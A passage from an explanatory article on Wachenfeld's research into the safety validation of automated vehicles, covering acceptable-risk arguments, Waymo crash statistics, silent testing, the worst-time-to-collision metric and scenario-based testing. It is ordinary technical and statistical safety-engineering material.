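His cap only partly answers this objection. It keeps the total harm small, but an increase is not acceptable just because it disappears in the national statistics. Thirty-nine fatal accidents are a tenth of all those on German motorways in 2013. Investigators and families would know which of them involved an automated car, even if a statistician could see no change in the trend. Oddly, the method also allows more deaths in countries with more erratic accident figures.

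Wachenfeld has better arguments for accepting some risk. Someone who meets an automated car on one trip in a hundred has less than 1% of its user's exposure. Society already lets inexperienced drivers onto the road without asking everyone else, although in his model they are only a fifth as safe as the benchmark. Keeping the cars off the road can also lead to deaths. If the cars are safer, a more dangerous human drives every kilometre that the strategy prevents them from driving, and Wachenfeld counts the resulting accidents as lost safety when he evaluates the simulations. These arguments justify a cautious introduction better than a ban, but none of them justifies 39 rather than 3, or establishes who may consent on behalf of everybody else.

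A few months later, in 2017, the German government's ethics commission on automated driving asked for a "positive risk balance", meaning proof that the system will cause fewer collisions than human drivers (Kauffmann et al., 2022). This is close to the single requirement that Wachenfeld had given up because nobody could prove in advance that it was met.

### What Waymo's 271 million miles can prove

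Wachenfeld cited Google's self-driving project as an example of vehicles that start in a small area and spread from there, an approach he called "seed automation". That project grew into the robotaxi company Waymo. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. The distances that Waymo lists for its five operating areas add up to 271.3 million miles, or 437 million kilometres.

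The difference comes to 841 injury crashes, as Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reported. From such differences and percentages one can work back to approximate totals:

| Severity | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 |
| Airbag deployed | 435 | 78 |
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 |

Chance cannot explain gaps of this size. In the serious-injury row, human drivers would have had 58 crashes over the same distance, so the distance factor is 58. Waymo had three, and with three crashes a factor of 7.8 is enough to prove a vehicle safer at 5% error. Even the highest true rate that is plausible given three crashes is about 87% below the human rate.

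Any remaining doubt is about the comparison, which Waymo made. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a journal study of the first 56.7 million miles, matched the human figures to the same places and types of road and vehicle, as a fair benchmark requires. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found a smaller but still large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Another limit, according to Quartz (2026), is that the cars in the data drove only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance.

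Deaths are a different matter. At the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance. The possible verdicts at 5% error are:

| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 | Just short of proof that Waymo is safer |
| 1 to 6 | No proof either way |
| 7 or more | Less safe |

The serious-injury category includes fatal crashes, so Waymo can have had at most about three fatal crashes. That puts it at or near the top of the table, but doesn't clearly prove that its death rate is lower than human drivers'. If Waymo has had no deaths, a slightly higher human benchmark would be enough to prove it. With even one death, the human rate would have to be at least 1.75 per 100 million miles. The national rate is also a rough benchmark for Waymo because it includes fast rural roads. The large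 drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely but does not prove it.

This is roughly the course Wachenfeld predicted, in which proof of safety comes during use, first for the common kinds of accident and much later for the rare ones. He did not model a regulator that steps in before any accident has happened. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars, and Waymo then paused its freeway rides nationwide, as Sataua reported. The company said there had been no collisions or injuries, and its service on city streets continued.

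A limit based only on accidents would not have changed. Wachenfeld's strategy allowed for near misses as a further level of severity, but to use them he would have needed a benchmark for how often human drivers nearly crash, which police accident statistics do not record.

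## Test methods, joint papers and later career

### Accidents that almost happen

Winner, Wachenfeld and Philipp Junietz, another doctoral student at FZD, wrote "Validation and Introduction of Automated Driving", a chapter of *Automotive Systems Engineering II*, edited by Winner, Prokop and Maurer (2018). In it, they called the near misses that police statistics leave out "dark matter". Road traffic has no reporting system for such incidents, unlike aviation and health care.

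The chapter gives more than ten billion kilometres as the test distance for a motorway car twice as safe as the benchmark. Two million cars would cover that distance in a year if each drove 5,000 kilometres on motorways. The distance is longer than the release chapter's 6.62 billion kilometres, mainly because the distance factor is up to 20 instead of 10. By the Poisson formula, the longer test raises the car's chance of passing from about 50% to almost 80%.

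To learn more from less driving, the authors split the number of accidents into two factors:

accidents = critical situations × probability that a critical situation ends in an accident

The first factor depends on the driver's behaviour and the surrounding traffic, and the second on how well everyone involved reacts. A cautious automated car should get into fewer of the situations human drivers know, such as tailgating. But it will also get into new ones, because it perceives the road differently and other people behave differently around it.

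Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers get into 1,000 critical situations over some distance and 1% of those end in an accident, for a total of ten. Automated cars that get into only 200 of these situations and handle them equally well have two accidents. But if they also get into 100 critical situations of a new kind, and 10% of those end in an accident, their total rises to 12 and the roads are less safe than before.

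Critical situations are much more common than accidents, so engineers could estimate both factors sooner than they could count deaths. The authors admitted that the model is too simple, because one probability cannot cover every type and severity of accident. Using it also requires ways to collect and recognise critical situations, and Wachenfeld worked on both.

### VAAFO: testing without control of the car

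Wachenfeld and Winner presented Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation (VAAFO) at a driver assistance workshop in 2015. The test car carries the automation software but doesn't connect it to the steering or brakes, so the software's mistakes endanger nobody. While a human or an earlier automated system drives, the software receives the real sensor data and calculates what it would do, and a simulation moves a virtual car accordingly.

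Wang (2021) developed the method further for his doctorate under Winner, in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*. One difficulty is that the sensors measure from the real car's position. If the virtual car brakes at 3 metres per second squared while the driver keeps a constant speed, the two are 1.5 metres apart after one second and 37.5 metres apart after five. Wang converts the positions of surrounding objects to the virtual car's point of view, but the conversion becomes less reliable as the gap grows. He therefore limits how long each virtual car runs and regularly starts a new one.

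A ring buffer stores the most recent data and overwrites the oldest. When a trigger fires, the system saves the contents, so engineers get data from just before the event without storing the whole trip. In the 2018 chapter, the trigger is a large discrepancy between the real drive and the simulated one. A discrepancy alone does not show that the simulated drive was wrong, since the human driver may have made the mistake. Wang supports his triggers with an index of how critical the situation is for the virtual car.

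The method's basic limit is that other road users react only to the real car. If the virtual car brakes hard, the car behind it in the data may drive through it, although in real traffic its driver might have braked too. The simulation also can't show whether other drivers would have let the virtual car into a gap. A short lifetime keeps these errors small, but it hides mistakes that take longer to develop, such as choosing the wrong lane well before a junction. The real car's sensors also can't detect a pedestrian who would be visible only from the virtual car's position.

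Engineers cannot simply add VAAFO kilometres to the distance in the accident statistics, because a simulated collision causes no injuries and they can only guess its severity. Wachenfeld describes the same problem when test drivers intervene to prevent an accident. Because engineers do not know how severe the accident would have been, they can use the interventions to compare automated cars with each other but not with human drivers. VAAFO is therefore more useful for finding faults than for proving that a car is safe.

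Later work has mostly used it in that way. In *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (2022), Wang, Storms and Winner proposed a version that assesses safety during the drive. In *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles* (2024), Wang, Storms and colleagues extended silent testing to the search for dangerous situations that nobody had listed in advance. Wang's web page *Verification and validation* also describes a test of software that detects lane markings, and demonstrations of whole driving systems in cities and on highways.

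### Worst time to collision

To cover the sudden braking or swerving that ordinary time to collision ignores, Wachenfeld and co-authors presented a more pessimistic measure, the worst time to collision (WTTC), at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium in 2016. The reference page Criticality Metrics' *Worst Time To Collision (WTTC)* defines it in this way:

WTTC(A₁, A₂, t) = the smallest s ≥ 0 for which d(p₁(t + s), p₂(t + s)) = 0, over all p₁ in Tr₁(t) and p₂ in Tr₂(t)

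A₁ and A₂ are two road users, d is the distance between them, and Tr₁(t) and Tr₂(t) are all the paths a motion model allows them to take from time t. The WTTC is the shortest time in which they could touch if both made the worst possible movements. The WTTC is infinite if no pair of paths leads to contact.

Take two cars 30 metres apart, and a model that lets each car speed up or brake at up to 8 metres per second squared:

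| Rear car's extra speed | Ordinary time to collision | Worst time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | Infinite | 1.9 s |
| 10 m/s | 3.0 s | 1.4 s |

Few cars can accelerate that hard, but the exaggeration is deliberate. Wagner, Knoll and colleagues explain that a measure for safety tests must not rate a dangerous scene as harmless, because engineers would then miss the fault. They cite a worst-case estimate of the time to collision as an existing way to meet this requirement.

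The disadvantage is that the measure produces many false alarms. Two cars passing each other on a country road could swerve into each other, so their WTTC is short even when both drivers do everything right. A long WTTC is more informative. If it is ten seconds, no collision can happen within that time, provided that the model covers every possible movement and the sensors have detected all road users. Engineers can then discard that part of the recording. Criticality Metrics therefore recommends the measure for selective recording and data filtering, and lists it as fast enough to calculate while driving.

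Junietz (2019), in *Microscopic and Macroscopic Risk Metrics for the Safety Validation of Automated Driving*, developed a finer measure for the scenes that remain, the Trajectory Criticality Index. The WTTC assumes the worst movements, whereas Junietz's index assumes that the driver tries to avoid a collision and rates how difficult the best way out would be. He applied it to highD, a set of recorded vehicle movements on German motorways. He estimated from the critical scenes how often accidents would occur, using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that predicts events rarer than any in the data.

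The most critical scene reached 38% on the index, where 100% corresponds to an accident. The estimate therefore depends on the curve continuing in the same way far beyond the observations. Junietz repeated the estimate with different reaction times, weightings and thresholds to see how much the result changed. His thesis also continues Wachenfeld's work on acceptable risk, with separate requirements for users, passers-by and society, and a strategy for introducing the vehicles after ten million test kilometres.

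### PEGASUS and scenario-based testing

Once engineers have found critical situations, they can recreate them deliberately instead of waiting for them on the road. PEGASUS, a German research project that ran from January 2016 to June 2019, studied this approach and worked on criteria, tools and scenarios for approving highly automated driving. Winner and colleagues distinguished its focus on what to test from the European project ENABLE-S3's focus on how to test it. Wachenfeld helped to formulate PEGASUS's scenario-based testing. Junietz, who worked with the project's partners, credits his diagram of it to Wachenfeld and co-authors.

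Engineers first describe a scenario in words, such as a car cutting in on a motorway. They then express it as ranges of speeds, distances and other parameters, and choose exact values for each test. To calculate the risk, they estimate how often each scenario occurs per hour of driving, simulate the automated car's response, and work out the expected number of accidents.

The number of combinations grows quickly as parameters are added. Ten parameters with ten values each give ten billion tests, which would take a computer more than 300 years at one test per second. Random sampling reduces the number of tests but can miss rare combinations, and it has to reproduce correlations between parameters, such as lower speeds in rain.

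Winner and colleagues therefore suggested splitting up the driving task. Accident researchers distinguish five steps at which a driver can fail: access to information, receiving it, processing it, deciding and acting. If engineers test each step separately, they only have to vary the parameters that affect it. For instance, a test of whether a camera detects a pedestrian in fog does not have to cover every state of the brakes. Christian Amersbach took up this idea in a thesis on functional decomposition and passed his doctoral examination in February 2020, according to FZD.

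The simulations also need checking. Car radar at 77 gigahertz has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. To reproduce its signals correctly, a computer would have to divide all surrounding surfaces into pieces of that size and have data on the angle and reflectivity of each one at every moment. Winner and colleagues considered this impossible at the time. Models of other road users were also too crude, and nobody could know in advance how people would behave around automated cars.

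They proposed checking whether a catalogue of scenarios is complete by counting surprises on real roads, meaning unwanted events that neither the specification nor the catalogue covers. Engineers add each surprise to the catalogue, and the number per kilometre should fall over time as the catalogue improves. Even then, a rare and deadly combination may still be missing, and finding it by chance could again require driving a very long distance.

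Choosing test scenarios is still an open problem. According to Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026), traditional testing would take decades or hundreds of millions of miles. Feng Guo, a lead data scientist at the university's transportation institute, says one of the key questions is how to select the scenarios.

### The 2018 comparison and later career

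In 2018 Junietz, Wachenfeld, Kamil Klonecki and Winner published "Evaluation of Different Approaches to Address Safety Validation of Automated Driving" at the IEEE conference on intelligent transportation systems. Klonecki had joined the car supplier Continental in 2016. The paper compares ways of validating automated vehicles. A later FZD study cites it for three reservations, namely that scenario tests have no direct equivalent in kilometres driven, that a description of scenarios can probably never include every real-world influence, and that old driving data may lose their value because traffic changes.

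Wachenfeld's employer and position after his doctorate are unconfirmed.

### Is there a way to avoid the kilometres?

The later study, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), reviews ten ways to reduce test driving, using automatic emergency braking as its example. Its six authors include Klonecki and Steven Peters, Winner's successor. Continental funded the work.

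| Approach | How it saves distance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count faults instead of harm | Most false braking causes no crash | Neglected links between the causes distort the result |
| Split the fault into steps | Frequent triggers take less driving to measure | Figures from an older system may not apply |
| Use redundancy | Engineers test independent channels separately | Channels may fail for the same reason |
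| Accept less certainty | A weaker proof needs fewer kilometres | Hard to justify |
| Evaluate continuously | The test can stop as soon as the result is clear | Saves little if no faults occur |
| Include earlier knowledge | Experience with older cars counts | No agreed way to convert it into numbers |
| Choose difficult routes | Faults occur more often | No established correction for the bias |
| Extrapolate from near-failures | Near-failures are more common | Depends on how engineers measure nearness |
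| Replay old recordings | No new drive is necessary | No validated conversion to new sensors |
| Test scenarios | Engineers create rare events on purpose | No agreed threshold for completeness |

If one false braking in a hundred causes a rear-end collision, the acceptable rate of false braking is a hundred times the acceptable rate of collisions, so a test that counts false brakings needs only a hundredth of the distance of one that counts collisions. This works if the one-in-a-hundred figure is right. That figure is harder to establish for an automated car, because the system influences which situations it gets into.

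The simplest way to shorten the test distance is to lower the required certainty. The emergency-brake example in ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise without a technical defect, uses a confidence of only 67%. By the standard's formula, 99% would take about four times the distance. Betschinske and colleagues, citing Wachenfeld's thesis, add that a system must also be much better to pass a stricter test. They found no publication that recommends reducing the kilometres in this way, and warn that an unjustified reduction could count as negligence.

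They concluded that every approach has gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace driving on real roads. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, and most of the detailed analysis concerns an assistance system with a driver on board. But the conclusion is credible, particularly because the company that paid for the study would have benefited from shorter tests. They considered research on the events that precede a fault the most valuable, because engineers also learn from it how the system behaves. Wachenfeld had collected critical situations for a similar reason.

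For level 3 vehicles, they quote a draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests about as much road testing as for current level 2 systems. The usual calculation would give a distance too long to drive. A manufacturer that followed the draft would therefore have to rely on other evidence, or release the car while its accident rate was still uncertain, as Wachenfeld's usage strategy allows.
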